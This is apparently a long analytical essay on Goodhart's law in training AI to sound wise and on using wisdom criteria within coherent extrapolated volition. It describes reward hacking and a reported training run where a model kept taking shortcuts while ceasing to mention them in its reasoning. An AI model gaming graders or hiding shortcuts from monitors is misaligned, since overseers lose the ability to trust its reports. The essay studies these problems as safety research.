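If wisdom and skill at sounding wise both have a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 has an expected wisdom of 2. If skill at sounding wise has a variance of 9 instead, the expected wisdom is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. When people differ much more in how wise they can sound than in how wise they are, a high score mostly reflects skill at sounding wise.

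That comparison makes the second case look worse than it is, because about 1 answer in 10 scores at least 4 there, compared with 1 in 430 in the first case. In the second case, 1 answer in 430 scores at least 8.9 or so, and an answer with that score has an expected wisdom of 0.9. Equally strict selection therefore yields a bit less than half as much wisdom in the second case as in the first, rather than a fifth.

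In both cases, answers with higher scores are still wiser on average. Someone who picks the top answer and takes its score at face value will overestimate its wisdom, but they couldn't have picked better with the information they had. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can discount the score using Bayes' theorem, as the formula above does.

All of this depends on the distributions being normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the goal and the measure occur. When they occur often enough to give the distribution of gaps a long tail, optimizing the measure can become useless for the goal or harmful to it. They call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

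A small change to the first case shows how selecting from more answers can produce worse advice. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick, perhaps a phrase the grader overrates, that adds 10 points to the score and has nothing to do with wisdom. The best-scoring of 100 answers probably doesn't contain the trick, and its expected wisdom is about 1.6. With 3,000 answers, the best-scoring one almost certainly does contain it, and expected wisdom falls to about 0.6.

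### When the answers themselves change

Unlike selection, training changes how the model writes. In the earlier case where both variances are 1, if training adds 3 points of skill at sounding wise to every answer without affecting wisdom, an answer that scores 4 has an expected wisdom of 0.5. A grader who still uses the old formula would expect 2.

Training could have this effect through causal Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal. Someone who notices that the headstone letter leaves out the price will often say that they don't have the whole picture, but teaching people to say this doesn't make them notice the missing price. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and training against it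 then produces longer answers that are no better. Longer answers also scored higher in Grossmann's interviews, so a model trained on those scores might learn to write longer answers before it learned perspective-taking.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where the correlation held. Few of the people Grossmann interviewed considered more than one or two points of view, and within that range, more was probably better. A model under pressure to consider perspectives might give those of Dawn, Ralph, Curt, their spouses, the stonemason and the late parents. Nobody in Michigan answered like that, so the interviews can't tell us whether such an answer is wise, and Ralph's wife would probably stop reading. (Extrapolated volition raises a similar worry, since idealized reflection is a long way from anything psychologists have scored.)

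In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy on purpose, as a job candidate might after reading the scoring manual. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this but thought later ones might. The models still showed milder problems. As optimization continued, the score they were trained on kept rising, while a separate score standing in for true quality eventually fell.

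### Graders that work at scale

Training needs far more grading than a pair of psychology students could do, so the markers are easy to optimize only if a computer can recognize them. Language models can do this, and in *Shadows of Wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) used them to classify metacognitive and moral content in people's narratives. That study is the basis for Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that models might grade one another. A program that can code thousands of transcripts for researchers can also provide the reward in training.

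Automated grading also works for more demanding criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 law and finance tasks with 19,356 rubric criteria, all written by 182 professionals. Some of the criteria assess how well an answer handles uncertainty. On a sample of 101 tasks, two experts who graded the same answers agreed at a kappa of 0.59. The best language models agreed with the experts at about 0.60, so replacing one expert with a model did not reduce agreement.

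That result doesn't make the model a safe grader for training. When two experts disagree about an ordinary answer, they may just be making occasional mistakes, but training can reinforce a grader's mistakes, because the model is rewarded for answers the grader wrongly passes and then writes more like them. Suppose a grader passes every answer that fits a family's situation, plus 5% of those that don't. If half of the model's answers fit, then 95% of the passing answers do, and rewarding them should help. If only 1% fit, then 17% of the passing answers do, and most of the rewards go to answers the grader passed by mistake. The same grader and rubric could therefore improve a model that already gives good advice fairly often and mislead one that rarely does.

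Akyürek and colleagues required each grading criterion to cover a single aspect of the answer and to be clearly true or false. These rules make sense for consistent grading, but they suit some parts of wise reasoning better than others. "Mentions that Dawn has already ordered the stone" meets both requirements. It is harder to write a criterion for how much that fact should weigh against her failure to ask anyone, because this judgment involves several considerations at once.

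On the other hand, one *PRBench* criterion deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A rubric for the exploited child could likewise deduct points for recommending a compromise, which a count of markers wouldn't do. There is also some evidence that the *PRBench* rubrics don't simply reward saying more, since three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best ones. But nobody had trained those models on these rubrics, and a model rewarded for its score might learn to gain points from length in ways they hadn't.

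Rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately has worked better, because the reward depends on the facts as well as the wording. A reward for saying "I may be wrong" depends only on the wording, so reversing many reward models' bias against hedges would only make the phrase more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If researchers can apply it to hedges and mentions of different viewpoints, it might help distinguish markers that spread because the grader rewards them directly from markers that spread because they accompany better answers.

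### Google's accidental penalty

Reasoning models sometimes mention reward hacking in the steps they write before answering. Reward hacking means getting credit without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a case in which a reward depended on what a model wrote about its reasoning. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

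| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem grew during this run, although anyone who monitored the run by counting hacking-related words would have thought that it had more than halved. If the 26% increase is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This suggests that much of the drop in hacking-related words came from the model saying less about each shortcut.

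In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one pair of small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

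The size of the effect may differ between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models generally do better than OpenAI's on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might have been less able to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

### From shortcuts to wisdom markers

In Google's run, changing the wording was easier than changing the behavior. Something similar is probably true of advice. A model can add the sentence "but I only know your side of the story" to its answer to any letter, but to work out what the letter writer has left out, it needs some understanding of that particular family. If both earn the same points, training is unlikely to teach the model to work out what's missing.

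But wisdom training looks less harmful than the training of Google's model. Shortcuts could presumably earn that model credit for its task, whereas a reward for wisdom markers doesn't similarly encourage bad judgment. A model's advice might stay as good and merely become longer and more tentative. Real harm would be more likely if another part of the reward favored bad advice, as it might if users' approval counted and users preferred to hear that they were right. A model could then learn to acknowledge the other person's feelings and take the user's side anyway.

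Google's penalty also removed useful evidence, because a model that mentions a shortcut in its reasoning has usually taken one or is about to. Rewarding a marker instead adds text, which still dilutes the evidence because readers can no longer tell which hedges reflect doubt. But some of the added text may be useful regardless of why the model wrote it. Ralph's wife might think better of Dawn after reading that Dawn has carried the responsibility for six years, even if the model included this only because it was rewarded for mentioning other points of view.

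The added text could even improve the model's own judgment. As Johnson and colleagues explain, a language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has just written out Dawn's point of view may therefore give different advice from one that hasn't. Her point of view can only affect the advice if the model writes it first. Researchers could test for this effect by training one model to consider perspectives before it decides and another to add them afterward. If both gave equally good advice, considering perspectives first would not have improved the model's judgment.

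The most worrying difference is that shortcuts would be harder to detect in advice. Google could examine the solutions and see signs of hacking that the reasoning didn't mention. But if a model learned to sound wise while its advice stayed mediocre, most users and graders would see only the improved wording. Developers would need a second measure not used in training, such as whether the advice changes when one sibling is exploiting the other.

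### Rewarding the strategy together with the answer

Johnson and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce systems that often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise themselves. They suggest training a model in two steps, first to choose the right strategy, for instance by correctly identifying when to be intellectually humble, and then to carry it out. They also suggest giving the model a test case, asking for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only if the combination is correct.

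The second proposal would detect a model that shows the same markers in every case. When Willa's children are quarreling as equals, the correct combination might be to balance their interests and recommend a compromise. If one child is exploiting the other, it might be to recognize that this case is unusual and tell Willa to step in. A model that always says it is balancing interests and recommends compromise would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, but counting markers would reward it in both.

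If each case has one correct combination of strategy and advice, a model could still pass by predicting the advice and working backward to the matching strategy. It might associate the word "exploiting" with advice to intervene, then name context adaptability because the answer key pairs that strategy with intervening. It would earn the same reward as a model that started from the strategy. To tell the two apart, researchers could change the strategy that the model has written, let it continue from there, and see whether its advice changes.

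In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) address part of this problem by rewarding a model's written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without a monitor or labels of right and wrong. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, and their reasoning became more consistent with their output.

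This is encouraging because it suggests that training can make a model's words match its actions more closely, as well as less closely. But a closer match doesn't make either of them wise. If a person tosses a coin, writes down "heads, so Ralph should pay", and then tells Ralph to pay, the written account predicts the advice perfectly. The method could help make a stated strategy match the answer, but someone would still have to judge whether the strategy was good.

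To reward a model for knowing when to be humble, a developer needs a list of cases in which humility is right. For factual questions, the developer can make this list by checking which ones the model gets wrong, but for family quarrels, the developer has to rely on somebody's judgment. Johnson and colleagues propose training models to do what a wise human would do, or to give explanations that people find acceptable, and both proposals run into this difficulty. The first requires a way to identify wise humans without relying on the surface markers. The second seems likely to make matters worse, because a grader can accept an explanation that didn't influence the decision, and people already give extra credit to advisers who appear to deliberate.

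Johnson and colleagues also list more speculative changes to how models work, including a checkpoint that makes a model stop and reconsider, or look for outside verification, when its measured confidence falls below a threshold. The checkpoint relies on the model's measured uncertainty rather than its wording, so the model can't trigger it just by learning to hedge. But it wouldn't help with a model that confidently recommends compromise to everyone.

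Rewarding a model for stating a strategy creates another problem if the strategy is part of its written reasoning. Google avoids penalizing that reasoning so that people can still learn something from it, and a reward for naming the right strategy would again shape what the model writes there. A model might learn to write "I should be humble here" whatever else influenced its answer. Developers could reduce this risk by asking for the strategy in a separate statement and rewarding only that statement and the answer. They could then check whether the strategy a model reports also appears in its ungraded reasoning.

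## Wise-reasoning criteria as a condition on idealized reflection

To train a model to advise wisely, developers need someone who can say what good advice is, at least for the training cases. An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), tries to avoid relying on any developer's answers. It suggests that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want after better reflection, and act on that. The proposal therefore needs a standard for better reflection, and the criteria that psychologists use for wise reasoning look like a possible one.

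### What Yudkowsky proposed

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. In harder cases, an AI would model someone's mind and predict what they would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else.

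The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to notice when a prediction could easily have gone another way ("spread"), when a person's wishes contradicted each other ("muddle"), and when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). If there was too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop rather than guess.

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition because he thought programmers who write their own moral principles into an AI have no remedy if the principles are wrong. He expected that if he listed ten inalienable rights, at least three would be mistakes. He therefore meant extrapolated volition only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose a different procedure.

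Some critics doubt that better reflection would lead people to the same values. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) criticizes the assumption that there is a truer set of values to be discovered, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. But Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and thought the AI should shut down safely in that case. It would be more dangerous if people's reflections converged on something bad.

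### Which changes count as improvement

It is fairly clear what it would mean for Fred to know more about the boxes, but much less clear what it would mean for people to be "more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky explains the phrase with another story, in which Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines its model of Fred's mind and finds that the real cause of his decision is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

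This works because Fred wishes he were kinder. Suppose he is instead ashamed of pitying his enemies and wishes he were harder. The AI would use the same procedure to predict what he would think if he felt less pity, and this harder Fred might be horrified that he ever hesitated. If Fred has both wishes, the result may depend on which one the AI applies first.

Yudkowsky saw this danger and admitted that if only 20% of people cared about being nice, the other 80% might choose something terrible. But he didn't want programmers to favor compassion over hatred directly, because he thought that preference should come from people's own wish to be better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version in which people know themselves perfectly and have more self-control or ability to change themselves. This version is more definite, but Fred could use his new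 self-control to get rid of his pity.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Definitions of idealized preferences usually ask what someone would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Those requirements are themselves preferences about which preferences should count, so anyone who applies such a definition has already made a choice about what counts.

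### Strategies instead of values

Perspectival metacognition could help fill the gap. The AI would count a predicted change in someone's views only if the person reached it through reasoning that was humble, considered several points of view and took account of the particular situation. Fred's wish to be harder would not count if he never asked how his enemies saw things or whether he was wrong about them. The condition doesn't require any particular conclusion, so it might appeal to people with very different values. Yudkowsky was looking for advice that even enemies would give each other, and "consider that you might be wrong" seems like a good candidate.

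This proposal combines ideas from the literatures on extrapolated volition and the psychology of wisdom. Nobody appears to have published it, so the objections to it are not objections to a view anyone has defended.

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius has a related view about individual lives. According to a review of her book *The Reflective Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius describes how to choose what to value without saying what to choose. She thinks people should reflect with certain virtues, including perspective, self-awareness, and attentional flexibility, which includes knowing when *not* to reflect. A score for visible reflection would presumably miss attentional flexibility.

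Johnson and colleagues come closest in the AI literature. They suggest giving AI the right strategies instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's may be mistaken. An AI aligned to current values could make those values harder to improve. For example, an AI could have a bias toward inaction and avoid anything that risks harm according to even one of several conflicting human norms. It would need metacognition to find out what those norms are and to avoid overconfidence. They also want institutions to constrain AI systems, much as governments and markets constrain people, while everyone's values continue to develop.

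Johnson and colleagues' plan differs from extrapolated volition. They want an AI that reasons wisely as situations arise, so people could notice a bad decision and correct it. The AI in the combined proposal would apply wisdom criteria to imagined human reflections and act on what the imagined people concluded, so a mistake in the criteria could affect everything the AI did afterward.

Strategies are also less neutral than they look. A bias toward inaction favors whoever benefits from the status quo. For instance, freeing enslaved people would have risked harm according to slaveholders' norms, so an AI that strictly followed this bias would not have helped.

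### From a condition to a score

The Goodhart objection starts from the fact that one person could reflect in many ways. Their conclusions may depend on which facts they learn first, whom they talk to and how long they spend on the question. A condition on reflection specifies which of these possible reflections the AI should count.

The AI then has to recognize wise reasoning when it predicts it, so it will need something it can measure. One of the rules for rating wisdom in *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) assigns "High Wisdom" to anyone who scores high on humility, perspective-taking and reflection. The rule is unrelated to extrapolated volition, but a programmer who had to turn the condition into code might well write something similar.

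If the AI predicts many reflections and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will favor whatever raises the score, whether that is understanding the problem or just mentioning every viewpoint and hedging every claim. As with a model's answers to a letter, a larger search can produce a worse result, even if nobody intends to deceive.

The damage this does depends on the search. The imagined people are ordinary and uncoached, and in Grossmann's interviews such people tended to have somewhat better lives if they scored higher. An AI that predicted a few dozen reflections and discarded the most arrogant ones would probably do little harm.

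But two features of extrapolated volition make the problem worse. The AI chooses the conditions under which people reflect, including their conversation partners. If it picks the conversations that make them sound wisest, it is in effect coaching them. The imagined people also know far more than real ones, and in Arbital's version they know everything the AI knows, which would include how it scores them. Anyone who cared about the outcome would then have a reason to try to sound wise, like a job candidate who has read the scoring manual.

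Knowledge also changes what the markers mean. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental resources, and that wisdom might look different in a machine that has more of them. The same could be true of an imagined person who thinks much faster and knows much more. They should often be *less* uncertain than we are, so a score that rewards hedging would favor the reflections in which people had learned the least.

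### A balanced reflection on slavery

Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to reveal which of our normal practices later generations will see as crimes, as we now see slavery. So suppose that someone had built such an AI in the 1850s. It predicts how Amos, a moderate voter in Massachusetts, would reflect on whether to allow slavery in Kansas. In one of the predicted reflections, Amos concludes:

> I had thought of this as a quarrel between North and South. Then I read what a woman who escaped from Virginia wrote about the day her children were sold. She never had a vote, and the people taken to Kansas won't have one either. I can find nothing on the other side that weighs as much. Slavery is wrong, and it must stay out of Kansas.

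In another, he talks to different people and concludes:

> I have never lived in the South, so I may be missing something. A planter is thinking, I'll be ruined if I can't take my property west. A minister is thinking, I can't make a bargain with sin. Most settlers just want to farm in peace. What suits Massachusetts may not suit Kansas, and opinions there may shift either way. If the settlers vote, each side gives something up, and the quarrel can end without breaking the Union.

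The case for a vote is fluent and balanced. It admits ignorance, speaks from two other people's points of view, allows for change, adapts to local circumstances and ends in a compromise, so Grossmann's raters would probably have scored it much higher than the case against slavery. It is also wrong, because it treats human beings as property that their owners' neighbors may vote on. Amos includes everyone's point of view except that of the enslaved people, who have the most at stake.

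The programmers could respond by requiring a reflection to consider everyone affected. The search might then select one in which Amos adds, "The slaves would suffer terribly, and this troubles me more than anything, but a war would be worse for them too." The programmers couldn't tell from the wording whether this was an honest judgment about how to avoid a disaster or a sentence that satisfied the new requirement and changed nothing.

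Two flaws could explain why the AI chose the vote. Amos may never have seriously considered anyone else's point of view, and the AI may have given him credit for phrases that suggested he had. That would be a flaw in the implementation, and better measurement would fix it. Or Amos may have been sincerely humble and curious about the planter, the minister and the settlers, and still thought enslaved people counted for less. Then the flaw would be in the definition, because an AI that measured humility and perspective-taking perfectly would select the same reflection.

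Lees and Young's Machiavellian manipulator, who is good at taking perspectives but has no moral aspirations, is an even clearer case of a flaw in the definition. Adding moral aspirations to the condition, as the common wisdom model does, would help, but programmers would then have to say what shared humanity requires and whom it includes. They would be choosing values again, which the focus on strategies was supposed to avoid.

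### Defining the condition by the ability

Programmers might say they always meant the AI to count a reflection only if the person really understood the problem, whether or not the reflection included hedges and lists of viewpoints. The vote would fail that test however good it sounds.

Yudkowsky explains the difficulty with a reply of this kind in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A philosophy student tells a chess programmer to make the program play good moves, meaning wise, highly informed ones that nobody will later regret. The programmer can't use this advice, because a program needs a test it can compute, such as whether a sequence of moves ends in a win. Even if the program can't search every sequence, such a test gives it something definite to approximate. Nobody has a similar test for whether Amos really understands slavery.

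Defining wise reasoning by the ability is still better than defining it by its signs, because programmers can then recognize when a measure has failed. The AI would also have better evidence than Grossmann's raters. In the story about Steve, it could see that Fred's stated reason wasn't what moved him. It could rerun Amos's reflection with one fact changed, so that the people taken to Kansas as slaves included his own children. If he no longer wanted to leave the matter to a vote, then respect for local opinion had not decided his original answer.

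Tests like this are much harder to pass by accident than a test that counts viewpoints. They improve the implementation but don't remove the problem, since a large enough search could still find reflections that pass every listed test and fail one nobody thought of. They also can't help with a consistent Amos who would accept the vote even for his own children.

### Searching less

The AI could also search less hard. Yudkowsky would let an AI try more than one way of extrapolating people's wishes, provided it considers few options, accepts one that is good enough instead of looking for the best, and looks only for coherence. Any wise-reasoning condition breaks the last rule. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers should get perhaps three attempts at finding an acceptable procedure, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, choosing one reflection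 out of a million would be about 20 bits of influence.

Accepting a good-enough reflection instead of the top-scoring one can make an AI much less likely to choose an empty display. Suppose that 10,000 of a million predicted reflections reach a moderate score. Of these, 9,900 are sound, and the other 100 are empty displays with the highest scores. An AI that takes the top score is certain to choose a display, while one that picks at random from the 10,000 has a 1% chance of doing so.

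But this works only if most of the reflections that pass are sound. If 6,000 of the 10,000 are displays, a random choice will be bad 60% of the time. Amos's situation may be closer to this, since many respectable people he could have talked to in the 1850s would have led him toward a compromise. A smaller search is also less likely to find an unusually good reflection. If only one in 100,000 takes proper account of the woman from Virginia, an AI that looks at 50 will almost certainly miss it.

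Searching less partly remedies a flawed implementation, but if the definition itself is flawed, it only makes the AI follow that definition less closely.

### Checking the conclusions as well

Another reply is to check a reflection's conclusion as well as its process. Some conclusions depend on facts. If Amos favors a vote because he expects it to keep the peace, an AI that can predict years of fighting in Kansas can reject his reasoning.

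*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes extrapolated volition for being "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what people would want. The paper would add a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Humanity's wishes, even idealized ones, could not override this standard, so an AI could not deceive people even if it concluded that they would approve on reflection.

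These checks would catch a reflection based on false predictions but not Amos's moral mistake, because a vote on slavery could be honest, competent and lawful, and Amos could be right about every fact. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) comes closer by proposing a different target for AI, which is to protect a minimum level of welfare for existing moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), along with the people and institutions that allow moral philosophy to develop. That would rule out slavery as long as enslaved people counted as moral patients, but many Americans in the 1850s would have refused to give them equal standing.

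Programmers could forbid any conclusion that permits slavery. Yudkowsky objects that fixing the outcome in advance makes extrapolation a farce, and that programmers have no right to decide for everyone. This is a good argument against a long list of rules, but it is less convincing against a ban on slavery, which abolitionist programmers would have been right to insist on. However, slaveholding programmers, just as sure of themselves, could have used the same power to protect slavery.

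### Letting the person review the result

Perhaps the AI should show Amos both reflections and let him decide. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is right among friends. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks their friends should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. For an AI, he considered a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

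Yudkowsky was uneasy, however, about giving the past a veto over the future. If people from 1800 could have seen the America of 2000, some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but others would have been appalled that federal law had imposed abolition on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

Amos would be a poor judge for the same reason. The vote sounds fair and is close to what a moderate already believes. Readers tend to prefer balanced advice about strangers and agreeable advice about themselves, and here both preferences favor the vote. If he rejects the antislavery reflection and nothing changes, the people already enslaved continue to be harmed.

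*Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a 2022 essay, describes how reviewers could share the mistakes of the system they are reviewing. Suppose researchers who believe in astrology build a simulated world for people to reflect in, and adjust it until the planets govern people's lives, as they think happens in reality. Someone who spends ages in that world will come out believing in astrology, and the researchers will see nothing wrong. If the result looks strange to them, they can't tell whether it is nonsense or wisdom they don't yet understand.

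Review would work much better if Amos were not the only reviewer. The woman from Virginia would have seen at once what was wrong with the vote. In this respect, Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate everyone, not just those whom somebody considers wise, is a better safeguard than a test of perspective-taking, because she wouldn't have to rely on Amos to imagine her point of view. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, and about one American in eight was enslaved in 1860. Later in the same essay, he became less sure that such rules belonged in the starting procedure. This safeguard doesn't help those the programmers leave out, such as animals or people not yet born, unless those who are included care about them.

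### Whether judging wisdom takes wisdom

All these replies require someone to decide what to test, when a reflection is good enough and who should review it. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* calls this a kind of "conservation of wisdom". People want to build an AI guided by wisdom they don't yet have, but choosing well how it will find that wisdom requires some wisdom already. Johnson and colleagues leave a similar question open when they ask how humans would know if an AI had become wiser than they are.

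Yudkowsky's answer was to start with knowledge and speed of thought. People can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those improved selves for a better definition, and continue from there. Asking how they would define wisdom if they were wiser would be circular, because they would need the definition to know what "wiser" meant. He objected strongly to programmers using their own criteria of wisdom and kindness to decide whose wishes should lead, and called this "taking over the world by proxy". Much the same objection seems to apply to using psychologists' list of strategies to decide which *reflections* should count.

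Starting with only knowledge and speed is also risky. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* imagines doing this to a robot vacuum cleaner. With a map of the whole Earth and a better planning method, the robot would vacuum the whole Earth without ever considering whether it should care about anything else. People can change their goals as they learn, but they might not. If Amos knew every detail of Kansas politics, he might just design a cleverer compromise. Reflection may therefore need some condition from the beginning, even if nobody is wise enough to write a very good one.

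The conservation principle can't be completely strict, though, because people often recognize mistakes they couldn't have avoided themselves. Someone who has no idea how to end slavery can still notice that Amos's list of viewpoints leaves out the enslaved. So wise-reasoning criteria have a more modest use, in which the AI treats a low score as a reason to continue a reflection rather than discard it. It could let the Amos who opposes slavery hear from the planter and the minister, and let the Amos who wants a vote hear from the woman whose children were sold. If only one of them changed his mind, that would be better evidence than the wording of either reflection. But someone would still have to decide whom Amos should hear from and when he had heard enough, and many people in the 1850s would not have included the woman.
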